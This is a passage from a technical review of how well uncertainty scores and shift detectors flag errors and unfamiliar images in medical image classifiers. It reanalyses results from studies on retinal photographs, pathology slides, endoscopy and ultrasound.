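Here f is the list of features of image x, m_c is the average list for class c, and Σ describes how the features of training images vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A difference of 0.5 from the class average is only half a standard deviation in the first feature, which is common, but it is five standard deviations in the second, which makes the image look unlike the training images.

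The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new image to one of the closest training images, so it doesn't assume that each class forms a single cloud. Cosine distance compares the direction of the new image's feature list with that of each class average and ignores its length. ViM measures how much of the new image's features lies along directions in which the training images hardly vary, then combines this with the raw class scores. All of these scores need the network's features, so a hospital usually can't add them to a commercial product that outputs only a diagnosis and a probability.

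In the OCT study, one feature-based measure, cosine distance, was far better than entropy at finding unfamiliar diseases, but another, Mahalanobis distance, was worse. Araújo and colleagues suggest that Mahalanobis distance did poorly because the features did not follow the bell-shaped distribution it assumes.

The same team also trained networks with an extra "none of these" output, using four scans of each unfamiliar disease as examples. The probability of that output detected the unfamiliar diseases with an AUROC of 0.935, but the AUROC was only 0.671 for colour photographs, which were not among the examples. The extra output had learned to recognise particular diseases. Cosine distance in the same network worked on both, with AUROCs of 0.911 for the diseases and 0.992 for the photographs.

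### Three grades of shift

OpenMIBOOD tests feature distance and output uncertainty over a wider range of shifts. Gutbrod and colleagues used 14 datasets and trained three classifiers: one for dividing cells in microscope images of tumours, one for instruments in surgical videos, and one for Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The shifts come in three grades. The mildest keeps the same classes but changes the scanner, the MRI setting or the amount of smoke in the video. The middle grade adds content such as other tumour types, other instruments or stroke damage. The most severe uses images from a different medical field or part of the body. They tested 24 scores that can be added to a trained network, and the table gives the AUROC for six.

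| Shift | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis, one layer | ViM | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells: other scanners | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Cells: other tumour types | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Cells: cervical cells, breast needle samples | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Surgery: smoke | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
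| Surgery: other instruments and operations | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Surgery: bowel polyps, eye surgery | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Brain MRI: other scanner or MRI setting | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Brain MRI: stroke, tumours, CT scans | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Brain MRI: heart and abdomen | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

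Dropout performed almost the same as plain softmax throughout. Both detected cells from other scanners little better than chance, and in three rows their scores were well below 0.5, which means the classifier was more confident about shifted images than familiar ones. When it labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames but 94% on frames from robotic operations on pigs. The features of those frames lay mostly near the grasper class, so the network apparently used that label for unfamiliar instruments.

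Some of this confidence is justified. The classifier was also very confident when it answered "no instrument" for bowel polyps. According to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, only ten of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument, so "no instrument" is correct for the other 990. Low uncertainty on those 990 images counts as a failure to detect the shift, but a hospital using uncertainty to find wrong answers would want it to be low.

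The smoke result has a different weakness. The familiar test frames all come from one operation that the network had not trained on, whereas the smoky ones come from five operations, four of which also supplied training frames. The network may have been more confident on frames from operations it had trained on, with or without smoke, which could explain an AUROC as low as 0.32.

For cells from other scanners, distances in the last layer of features reached at most 0.60, but Mahalanobis distance over several layers reached 0.99. Early layers respond to colours and edges, which change with the scanner. The network had lost most of that information by the last layer, as expected from the argument about discarded features.

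The multi-layer method had an advantage in these tests because it learned how to weight the layers from examples of familiar and shifted images, some from the same datasets as the test images. It did much worse on a tumour type whose images came from the same scanner and institute as the training images. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its success depends heavily on differences in equipment and image appearance. Many of the datasets with unfamiliar tissue or disease also came from other equipment, so a high AUROC on them does not show that the method recognises a new disease.

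Even without that method, feature distance was clearly better than output uncertainty on brain MRI and usually better on other medical images. But on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, scores based on probabilities or raw class scores tended to do better. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, so their features may form more compact groups. The pixel values in two of their medical datasets had a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with 0.23 for ImageNet, but they did not test whether this caused the difference in performance.

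The benchmark has only one trained network for each task and between 181 and 427 familiar test images, so small differences between scores mean little. Unlike the pathology benchmark of Oh and colleagues, it also leaves out deep ensembles. The OCT results suggest an ensemble could do much better than softmax on the most severe shifts.

Adding more networks may not be enough to detect a new scanner, because they can all learn to ignore the same differences. It is better to check the networks' early layers or the distribution of brightness in the images. A hospital can also compare averages over hundreds of images, which may reveal a change too faint to flag in any single image.

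## After a shift, does uncertainty still find the errors?

Uncertainty usually still finds errors after a shift, but less reliably than on familiar images. It doesn't have to rise on shifted images, as long as it is still higher for wrong diagnoses than for right ones. In most tests, referring the most uncertain shifted images still removes more errors than referring images at random. But some errors get through with low uncertainty, and in one large endoscopy test nearly all of these confident errors were missed disease.

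### Referral on Indian photographs

Band and colleagues tested their EyePACS-trained networks on 42,670 other photographs from EyePACS, the American collection, and on 2,929 from APTOS, the Indian collection. They referred the most uncertain 50% or 70% of each test set and measured performance on the rest. The table shows four of their twelve methods. Each ensemble has three members, and all figures are percentages.

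| Method | Diagnostic AUROC in India, none referred | 70% referred | Accuracy in India, none referred | 50% referred | 70% referred | Errors caught at 70%, India | Errors caught at 70%, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.2 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 68 | 91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 73 | 94 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 | 76 | 94 |
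| Ensemble of variational networks | 93.2 | 94.2 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 86 | 92 |

The last two columns follow from the accuracies. If the model's error rate is e on all cases and e_r on the share r that it keeps, referral has caught a share 1 − r·e_r/e of the errors. On average, referring 70% of cases at random would catch 70% of the errors and leave accuracy and diagnostic AUROC unchanged.

On the Indian photographs, all twelve methods were more accurate with half the photographs referred than with none referred. With 70% referred, ten were still more accurate than with none, the ensemble of dropout networks was about the same (87.6% and 87.7%), and only the single network was worse. Band and colleagues conclude that most methods failed on these photographs and that referring by uncertainty was no better than referring at random, but the accuracy figures don't support this as a general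 statement. The gains were still small compared with those on the American photographs, where the deep ensemble's error rate fell from 9.7% to 2.1%. On the Indian photographs it fell only from 12.5% to 9.9%.

Accuracy also shows that the uncertainty ranking failed among the most confident predictions. As referral rose from 50% to 70%, the deep ensemble's accuracy in India dropped from 92.4% to 90.1%, so the additional photographs it referred must have been classified correctly more often than the ones it kept. These figures imply an error rate of about 4% among the photographs between the 50% and 70% marks, and 9.9% among the 30% on which the ensemble was most certain. For the single network, the corresponding rates were about 9% and 14.6%. Uncertainty was still useful in the middle of the ranking, but a hospital would rely most on the confident predictions, where it was misleading.

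Referral was much worse than random when measured by diagnostic AUROC. The fall from 92.2% to 55.4% is compatible with an accuracy of 85.4% if the errors are concentrated in one class. Any diseased eye that the model correctly calls referable must have a higher score than any healthy eye that it correctly calls non-referable, so the diagnostic AUROC can't be lower than sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes the model gets right) times specificity (the share of healthy eyes it gets right). An accuracy of 85.4% requires at least one of these rates to be 85.4% or more. With an AUROC of 55.4%, the other can then be at most 0.554/0.854, or about 65%. For the deep ensemble, the same calculation gives at most 75%.

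So among the cases it was surest of, the single network got at least a third of one class wrong. We can't tell from the two figures which class it was. The most dangerous possibility, which would produce numbers like these, is that the retained set was mostly healthy eyes, with a minority of diseased eyes that the network confidently called healthy.

Wrong labels probably don't explain most of these confident errors. The ensemble of variational networks was tested on the same photographs with the same labels, and its error rate was only 6.0% with 70% referred. On the American photographs, it had been one of the weaker methods. Its diagnostic AUROC there was 85.4%, compared with 92.5% for the ensemble of dropout networks, so a developer choosing a method on familiar data would have chosen dropout.

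Diagnostic AUROC without referral was higher in India than in the United States for all twelve methods, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have seen no problem. The British National Health Service requires at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for automated retinopathy screening. Only the dropout methods met this standard on the American photographs, while essentially every method met it on the Indian ones. Band and colleagues found that the different share of referable cases couldn't account for the improvement, which leaves causes such as differences in the cameras or the patients.

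### More severe retinopathy

The training data in this experiment contained no photographs of grades 3 and 4, but when the model was tested on 3,524 of them, accuracy on the remaining photographs still rose steadily as more were referred. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy reached 100% after about half the photographs were referred. With the single network, reaching 100% required referring nearly 20 percentage points more.

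Every photograph in this test shows referable disease, so accuracy here equals sensitivity, and the test can't measure false alarms. Most of the missed cases had a predicted probability near 0.5. Severe disease mostly shows stronger versions of familiar signs, so most of the test cases should lie further inside the referable region than the training cases did, and those that fall outside it should be close to the boundary.

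The result was worse for the single network and two of the variational methods, where many of the wrong predictions on severe cases had low uncertainty. One of those two is the mean-field method, whose ensemble did best on the Indian photographs. So its uncertainty held up when the country changed but did poorly when severity changed, even though the disease and architecture were the same.

### Silent failures on four kinds of image

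Bungert and colleagues covered more kinds of images and shifts. The table gives the AURC of plain softmax confidence, in percent, where lower is better. Each figure for a shift is an average over all versions of that shift.

| Images | Familiar | Corruption | Acquisition shift | Manifestation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
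| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.69 | 8.18 | – | 12.1 |

The skin lesion classifier did well on images from two new hospitals but failed on two unseen subtypes, keratosis-like lesions (benign) and actinic keratosis (which the benchmark counts as malignant). AURC rose from 0.544% on familiar lesions to 49.3% on the unseen subtypes, but we can't tell from AURC alone how much of the rise came from lower accuracy and how much from poorer ranking of predictions by confidence. An AURC of 49.3% would require an error rate of about 81% if the errors were the least confident predictions, but only 18% if they were the most confident. A random ranking with 49% errors would also fit. The error rate on familiar lesions was at most about 10%, even with perfect ranking, so accuracy certainly fell. The contribution of ranking is unclear, but some of the benign lesions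 looked malignant by the standards of the training data, so some of the errors were probably confident.

Choosing another confidence score would not have fixed the classifier's failure on the unseen subtypes, where the AURC ranged from 45.5% to 51.1% across the nine scores that Bungert and colleagues tried. Monte Carlo dropout helped a little on other images, for example lowering the AURC for chest X-rays from other hospitals from 23.1% to 22.1%. Scores designed for a particular purpose often did worse at it than plain softmax. One score designed to detect unfamiliar images had an AURC of 51.4% on cell images from new batches, compared with 32.4% for softmax.

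Good results on familiar images did not guarantee good results after a shift either. On lung nodules, combining dropout with an "abstain" answer worked best on familiar scans, but it did worse than plain softmax on corrupted scans (9.04% against 8.18%) and slightly worse on unseen kinds of nodule.

Sometimes the direction of a change mattered as much as its size. Dropout made the scores worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones, at every strength. In one example, brightening a photograph of a malignant skin lesion made the skin look lighter and smoother, as it does around benign lesions, and the result was a silent failure. The classifier's confidence stayed high because the corruption had added evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

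### New hospitals and a new organ

Studies of lymph node slides report the misclassification AUROC, so they show directly how a shift affects the ranking of errors. Thagaard and colleagues trained networks on slides from six hospitals to find breast cancer metastases. They then tested the networks on slides from those hospitals, slides from a new hospital, and lymph nodes with colon cancer metastases.

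| Test slides | Accuracy, single network | Accuracy, ensemble | Misclassification AUROC, single network | Misclassification AUROC, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hospitals | 90.5% | 90.1% | 0.826 | 0.839 |
| New hospital | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0.777 | 0.823 |
| Colon cancer | 79.0% | 78.1% | 0.767 | 0.786 |

At the new hospital, accuracy went up, but the single network became worse at ranking its errors. The ensemble's ranking worsened much less. This is one of the clearer cases in which several networks find errors better than one, although the advantage shrinks again on colon cancer.

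For the ensemble, the AUGRC formula gives 0.019 on slides from familiar hospitals and 0.061 on colon cancer. If the ranking had been as good on colon cancer as on the familiar slides, AUGRC would still have risen to 0.052. Roughly four fifths of the deterioration therefore came from additional errors, and one fifth from weaker ranking. AUPR, which tends to rise with the share of errors, rose from 35.6% to 44.5%.

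Thagaard and colleagues recommend such algorithms as ready for clinical use, with reliable uncertainty estimates, as long as the cancer and organ match the training data. But they also write that none of the methods is sufficient to detect incorrect predictions. An AUROC of about 0.8 better fits the second judgement.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues moved a similar classifier from Dutch to Swedish slides. Its accuracy barely changed (91.4% and 91.8%), and the misclassification AUROC of plain softmax fell from 0.798 to 0.779. The ensemble's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.766 or 0.791, depending on which of the two conflicting figures for Sweden is correct. Either drop is larger than that of plain softmax, but it is unclear from these numbers whether the ensemble was still ahead at the new hospital.

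The choice of cut-off affected misclassification AUROC more than the change of hospital did. On the Dutch images, raising the probability needed to call a patch of tissue "tumour" from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the ensemble's misclassification AUROC from 0.818 to 0.891, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 87.5%. The higher AUROC doesn't benefit a hospital, because it comes from extra errors that the stricter cut-off creates on patches with intermediate probabilities, where entropy easily flags them.

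Uncertainty became much worse at finding errors when the slides showed a rarer type of breast cancer than when they came from a new country. Within the Swedish slides, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues compared ductal cancer, the common type, with lobular cancer, which infiltrates tissue in a less obvious pattern and is harder for pathologists to spot. Plain softmax had a misclassification AUROC of 0.829 for ductal cancer and 0.663 for lobular cancer. The ensemble did only slightly better, with 0.842 and 0.678.

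Both sets contained the same 3,480 healthy patches, so the difference in results must come from the cancer patches. The classifier made about 425 errors on the ductal set and 1,232 on the lobular set, so it missed at least 23% of the lobular patches and at most 12% of the ductal ones. The AUGRC for plain softmax rose from 0.012 to 0.065, and by its formula, nearly half of that rise came from poorer ranking. The network confidently classified many of the additional missed cancers as healthy tissue.

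### When the new images are easier

A shifted test set can also make a method look better than it is. *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* used lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals. For testing, it held out either hospitals that used the same make of scanner as the training hospitals or hospitals that used other makes. It tracked balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, as it removed the most uncertain tiles.

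The area under that curve was higher at the new hospitals. With new scanners, it rose from 0.906 to 0.940 for a single network and from 0.918 to 0.964 for an ensemble of five. This happened because some slides from the new hospitals had unusually large tumours. As a result, many tiles contained only tumour, and networks are most confident and most accurate on such tiles. Fewer tiles came from the edges of tumours, where the errors usually are.

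The single network's median balanced accuracy per slide fell from 0.80 to 0.74 with new scanners. It fell further, from 0.86 to 0.70, at new hospitals with a familiar scanner, which was supposed to be the milder shift. The familiar test set had only six slides, two from each training hospital, so one unusual slide could change the results.

The ranking of methods also changed under shift. With new scanners, an ensemble of variational networks had the best curve (0.974), although its result at the original hospitals was one of the weaker ones (0.896). Test-time augmentation did well at the original hospitals in that split, but at new hospitals with the familiar scanner it stopped improving once more than half the tiles had been set aside. No method was best throughout the benchmark, though ensembles usually did better than their single counterparts under shift. Results were similar for whole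 slides of bowel cancer from two new centres, where the task was to predict a genetic feature of the tumour. Setting aside uncertain slides raised accuracy on that task.

### Ensembles of foundation models

The ensembles described so far combine networks with the same architecture and training data. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues, 2026) instead combines five pathology foundation models, which are large networks that learn general features from huge collections of tissue images. The five models differ in size, training method and training data. Their features stay fixed, and each model gets its own small classifier. The classifiers learn partly by matching one another's predictions.

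The researchers trained this ensemble on lymph node slides from CAMELYON16 and tested it on slides from CAMELYON17. Wrong predictions had higher entropy than right ones, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.66. Cliff's delta equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so the misclassification AUROC was 0.83. This was better than both Monte Carlo dropout on a single foundation model and a conventional ensemble of five classifiers that all used one model's features. The mixed ensemble also did best when trained on CAMELYON17 and tested on CAMELYON16, although the other methods improved with the larger training set.

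The variety of features is a plausible reason for the advantage. Tchokponhoue and colleagues also trained classifiers independently on the five models and averaged them, but they tested this simpler ensemble only for accuracy, calibration and localisation, not uncertainty. The benefit could therefore come from the variety of models, the mutual training, or both.

Tchokponhoue and colleagues prove that the disagreement among K members, measured by mutual information, is at most (K − 1)/K² times the mutual training loss, or 0.16 times that loss for five members. They describe a smaller loss as reducing epistemic uncertainty, but training five models to give the same answer reduces their disagreement without necessarily making them more reliable on an unfamiliar slide. They acknowledge that too much alignment may harm the uncertainty estimates, and the result of 0.83 came from the version with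 less alignment.

The shift is also fairly mild. Going by the hospital counts that Thagaard and colleagues give, the two hospitals behind CAMELYON16 are among the five behind CAMELYON17. When the same method was trained and tested within CAMELYON17, the effect size was only 0.40, an AUROC of 0.70, so errors were easier to rank across collections than within one. This is possibly because the models trained on the smaller collection made additional errors that were easy to flag, as happened with the stricter cut-off on the Dutch slides.

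### Missed disease in endoscopy

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss of accuracy in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*. They trained five networks to tell abnormal findings, such as polyps and inflammation, from normal parts of the digestive tract. The ensemble's diagnostic AUROC was 0.994 when they split the images at random, but 0.723 when they trained on the 837 images with the most common resolution and tested on the 5,909 others.

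Referral still helped.

| Images kept | Accuracy on them | Errors among them | Share of all errors referred | Share with random referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.683 | 1,873 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.727 | 1,210 | 35% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.775 | 665 | 65% | 50% |
| 25% | 0.852 | 219 | 88% | 75% |

After the shift, uncertainty separated right from wrong predictions only weakly, although the difference was highly significant (p = 7.1 × 10⁻⁷⁷). The effect size of 0.30 corresponds to a misclassification AUROC of 0.65. On the random split, the p value was larger, at 1.9 × 10⁻²², but it implies an AUROC above 0.9 because it came from fewer than 50 errors. Average entropy rose from 0.095 to 0.290 after the shift for right predictions but fell from 0.509 to 0.406 for wrong ones, so the model was more confident in its errors, which were also more common.

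The type of error matters more than the overall accuracy. In the quarter of images the ensemble was most certain about, specificity was 0.985 and sensitivity only 0.611. Together with the accuracy of 0.852, these figures imply that about 205 of the 219 remaining errors were missed abnormalities. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that the method reliably picks out confident normal cases. By the same arithmetic, about 18% of its confident "normal" answers were wrong. Referral was very good at removing false alarms and clearly less good at removing misses. (Sensitivity on all the images was 0.461 in this analysis and 0.417 elsewhere in the paper.)

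An ensemble of networks was hardly better than a single network. Among the most certain quarter of predictions, accuracy was 0.852 when certainty was measured by the ensemble's entropy, 0.847 by the variance between its members and 0.843 by a single network's softmax confidence. Some of the uncertainty made clinical sense. Grades of ulcerative colitis, which can be hard to tell from normal tissue, had average entropies between 0.44 and 0.54, compared with 0.08 for severe inflammation of the oesophagus.

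The change in resolution isn't the only cause of the drop from 0.994 to 0.723. The shifted experiment had a small training set, and resolution may vary with the equipment or body part. The random split may also give results that are too good, because the collection doesn't record which images belong to the same patient, so near-identical views could end up on both sides of the split.

The team ran a similar test on images of the larynx. Accuracy rose from 0.726 for all 73 patients to 1.000 for the quarter with the most certain predictions, about 18 patients. Getting all of them right would not be surprising even with a true error rate of 10%.

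### Why the ranking survives or fails

A simple model helps explain these differences. Suppose a network's raw score for "diseased" minus its raw score for "healthy" follows a bell curve in each class, with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 1.5 for diseased images and −1.5 for healthy ones, and the two classes are equally common. The network classifies an image as diseased when the difference is above 0, and its confidence grows with the distance from 0. Different shifts move the curves in different ways.

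| Shift | Diagnostic AUROC | Error rate | Misclassification AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 7% | 0.90 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.98 | 16% | 0.84 |
| Both centres move halfway to 0 | 0.86 | 23% | 0.73 |
| Diseased images move to −0.75, healthy ones stay | 0.70 | 42% | 0.61 |
| The two centres swap places | 0.02 | 93% | 0.10 |

When every score falls by the same amount, as might happen if a new camera makes all images look a little healthier, diagnostic AUROC doesn't change. But more diseased patients now fall below the old cut-off, and uncertainty becomes somewhat worse at separating errors from correct predictions. Good diagnostic AUROC at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty still finds the errors there.

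When both centres move towards 0, the evidence for each diagnosis becomes weaker but keeps its meaning. Uncertainty rises for right answers as well as wrong ones, so it separates them less well. The endoscopy results fit this pattern closely. With the centres placed to give a diagnostic AUROC of 0.723, the model predicts an error rate of 34% and a misclassification AUROC of 0.64. The actual values were 32% and 0.65. For the random split, it predicts 4% and 0.94, also close to what the study found. Uncertainty got worse at finding errors by about as much as the classifier got worse at diagnosis, so a better formula for uncertainty probably wouldn't have recovered much. However, the model is too symmetrical to reproduce the large share of missed disease.

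Lobular cancer is closer to the row in which only the diseased images move. If a cancer lacks the features that the network learned to detect, the network confidently classifies the tissue as healthy. Its "tumour" answers remain trustworthy, but its "healthy" answers now include many missed cancers. Adding networks helps little, because they miss the same cancers. More severe retinopathy moves the diseased images the other way, further from the boundary, which is why the ranking still worked there.

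The swapped centres are an extreme version of what happened with some of the unseen skin lesions, whose rough surface and irregular shape now suggested the wrong diagnosis. The stronger this evidence was, the more likely the diagnosis was to be wrong. Referring uncertain cases would then send the right diagnoses to the clinician and accept the wrong ones without review.

The results on Indian retinal photographs fit none of the milder rows. If the shift had only weakened the evidence, the model predicts that, at a diagnostic AUROC of 0.922, referring 70% of cases would catch about 96% of the errors. The single network caught 68%. A minority of its scores must have been far on the wrong side of the decision threshold, perhaps because artefacts in the photographs imitated or hid signs of disease.

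Checking whether uncertainty still finds the errors requires the correct diagnoses. In the model, the familiar and swapped images have exactly the same distribution of uncertainty, but the misclassification AUROC is 0.90 for the familiar images and 0.10 for the swapped ones.

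## Can one score do both jobs, or can its parts divide them?

One score could in principle detect both misclassifications and dataset shift almost perfectly, but in tests the scores that are best at detecting shift are often poor at finding errors. Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into mutual information and expected entropy doesn't reliably produce one part that detects shift and another that finds errors. Using two different scores, one based on the class probabilities and one on the features, works better, although the benefit is small when the shifted images look much like the training images.

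### A perfect score for the other job

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 familiar images, of which the classifier gets 50 wrong, and 1,000 shifted images, of which it gets 200 wrong. A score that flags exactly the 250 errors is perfect for misclassification detection, but it flags only 20% of the shifted images, along with 5% of the familiar ones. A random shifted image scores higher than a random familiar one with probability 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the two tie with probability 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.77. Ties count half, so the AUROC for shift detection is 0.19 + 0.385 = 0.575. A researcher who tested only shift detection would therefore reject this score, even though it detects misclassifications perfectly.

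A score that flags exactly the 1,000 shifted images catches 200 of the 250 errors (80%) and also flags 800 of the 1,750 correct predictions (46%), which gives an AUROC for errors of 0.67 in the pooled set. That 0.67 comes entirely from the classifier's lower accuracy on shifted images. Within the familiar set or the shifted set alone, every image gets the same score, so the AUROC for errors is 0.5. A new hospital could not use this score to choose cases for review, because all its images come from the new source and would be flagged.

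These are both all-or-nothing scores. The table adds two finer rankings of the same 2,000 images.

| Ranking, most uncertain first | AUROC for shift | AUROC for errors, pooled | AUROC for errors, within each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, then all right predictions | 0.575 | 1 | 1 |
| All shifted images, then all familiar ones | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Shifted errors, familiar errors, shifted right, familiar right | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
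| Shifted errors, shifted right, familiar errors, familiar right | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |

The two jobs therefore conflict less than the first two rows suggest, because they differ only in how they rank errors on familiar images against correct predictions on shifted ones. Doing both with one score is still difficult in practice, because the score would have to measure both whether the diagnosis is doubtful and whether the image is unusual, and most scores measure mainly one of these.

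Guérin, Delmas and colleagues ran a similar test with real networks on everyday photographs in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They used the known source of each image to simulate a perfect shift detector, then counted how many of the network's errors it caught. When the shifted images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the 18 experiments. It missed a larger share when the shift was a change such as blur, or when it was a deliberate attack on the network.

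These shares depend on the mix of images. If 10 images out of 1,000 showed a disease absent from the training data and the classifier got 5% of the other 990 wrong, a perfect shift detector would flag only 10 of about 60 errors.

### Scores that suit one job

Oh and colleagues tested both jobs on microscope images of nine types of colorectal tissue. They left three types at a time out of training to serve as unseen classes. To produce errors, they corrupted images of the other six types with blur, colour changes and similar damage. The table shows their results for one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which they had pre-trained on labelled tumour slides. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The last column gives the AUROC, calculated from the rejection ratio with the formula given earlier.

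| Score | AUROC for unseen tissue types | Rejection ratio for errors on corrupted images | The same as AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.856 | 0.614 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.908 | 0.436 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.921 | 0.231 | 0.62 |
| ViM | 0.927 | 0.307 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble of four, predictive entropy | 0.888 | 0.595 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble of four, mutual information | 0.881 | 0.522 | 0.76 |

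ViM, which relies largely on the features, was the best at finding unseen tissue and among the worst at finding errors. A feature-based score can rank an unusual image as uncertain even when the unusual part doesn't affect the diagnosis. Oh and colleagues infer that finding unseen classes requires the detail in the features, whereas finding errors works better close to the network's output.

The same study has exceptions to this pattern. For breast tumour images, the study used a ResNet-50, an older type of network, which other researchers had pre-trained on 19 million unlabelled pieces of tumour slides. With this network, ViM was better than softmax at both jobs with each of three pre-training methods. With one of them, ViM's AUROC for unseen tumour types was 0.819 against 0.722 for softmax, and its rejection ratio for errors was 0.344 against 0.211.

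Accuracy was about 58% on these corrupted images and about 95% on clean ones, so the corruption caused most of the errors. Distance from the training data may help find errors in such a case because the images most affected by the corruption are both the most unusual and the most often misclassified.

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) found a similar division when the shift was a small object in the picture. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations, then tested them on images with these additions. On breast scans with a ResNet18 network, softmax had an AUROC of 0.558 for shift and 0.663 for errors, while Mahalanobis distance had 0.771 and 0.527. On skin photographs, Mahalanobis distance was far better than softmax at detecting the rulers (0.769 against 0.493) and almost as good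 at finding errors (0.621 against 0.640). Taking the maximum probability from Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble instead of a single network changed each result by less than 0.01.

### Uncertainty from another classifier

The uncertainty can come from a different classifier than the one that makes the diagnosis. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify the part of the fetus shown in an ultrasound image (abdomen, brain, femur or thorax). They trained others on the same images to identify the scanner, the type of image or the mother's body mass index group. The labels for these three extra tasks came from information stored with each image, so they required no extra work from experts. With four tasks, eight uncertainty methods and five training runs of each combination, they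 trained 160 models.

For almost every uncertainty method, the scanner classifier was best at detecting changes in image quality, both in images from another site and in images taken in Africa with less advanced machines. The scanner classifier has to learn the textures and noise that each of its three scanners produces in order to tell them apart, while the anatomy classifier does its job better if it ignores these features. An unfamiliar machine is also a semantic shift for the scanner classifier, because none of its three labels is correct.

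When the shifted images showed other parts of the fetus, the anatomy classifier was by far the best on images from the original source, but the scanner classifier was slightly ahead on images from the other site. This may be because the other site had used different probes or settings for some of its images.

Wong and colleagues then used each classifier's uncertainty to decide when the anatomy classifier should abstain. Using the anatomy classifier's own uncertainty generally left more accurate answers than using the scanner classifier's, both at the other site and on the African images. The diagnoses themselves can't explain this difference, because an anatomy classifier made them in every case. Even an image that clearly comes from a poor machine can show an easily recognizable femur.

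Under real shifts, the best shift detector was not the best guide to abstention, though the researchers had expected it to be. Bernhardt and colleagues had already found, on medical images like those in the training data, that a method can be good at one task without being good at the other.

### Carotid ultrasound at a second hospital

In *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues compared dropout with an ensemble on ultrasound scans of the carotid arteries in the neck. The networks classified patients as being at high or low cardiovascular risk. The shifted images were 87 carotid scans from a second hospital and 780 breast scans. The table gives the AUROC of each method's uncertainty.

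| Test | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the original data | 0.593 | 0.751 |
| Breast scans against the original data | 0.959 | 0.764 |
| Second hospital against the original data | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Errors at the second hospital | 0.547 | 0.445 |

On the original data, the ensemble was better at finding errors, while dropout was better at recognising breast scans as unfamiliar. At the second hospital, both methods detected the shift fairly well, but neither was clearly better than guessing at finding errors. With only 87 images there, a useless score could have an AUROC anywhere between about 0.38 and 0.62 by chance.

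Sarafi and colleagues recommend dropout where the data may shift and ensembles where confident predictions must be reliable, but their experiment is too confounded to support that as a general rule. The dropout system kept a pre-trained network fixed and trained only a few layers on top, while the ensemble retrained three other architectures. Either difference could explain the results on breast scans. The ensemble was also no worse than dropout at detecting shift on the second hospital's scans.

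The classifiers were also weak even on the original data, with diagnostic AUROCs of 0.595 for dropout and 0.649 for the ensemble. At the second hospital, the ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.467. Some of the apparent errors there may come from the labels, because "high risk" had a different definition in each dataset. In the original data, it meant that the patient had a cardiovascular event before the scan or within three years, whereas the second hospital's high-risk group had symptoms or an artery narrowed by more than 70%.

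### Do mutual information and expected entropy divide the work?

In theory, an ensemble already provides two specialised scores: mutual information for unfamiliar images and expected entropy for ambiguous ones.

Baur, Samek and Ma tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2025), using a public collection of chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. They compared 13 uncertainty methods, using a small ResNet and a small vision transformer. For the shift test, they mixed unaltered X-rays with an equal number altered with noise, motion blur, darkened edges, masks and other changes. The alterations lowered diagnostic AUROC by about 20%.

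The AUROC for detecting shift ranged from 0.55 to 0.99 depending on the method, while for detecting errors it was between 0.70 and 0.75 for most methods. These results are slightly optimistic because Baur and colleagues calculated predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information for each method and reported whichever did best on the task, whereas a hospital would have to choose one measure in advance.

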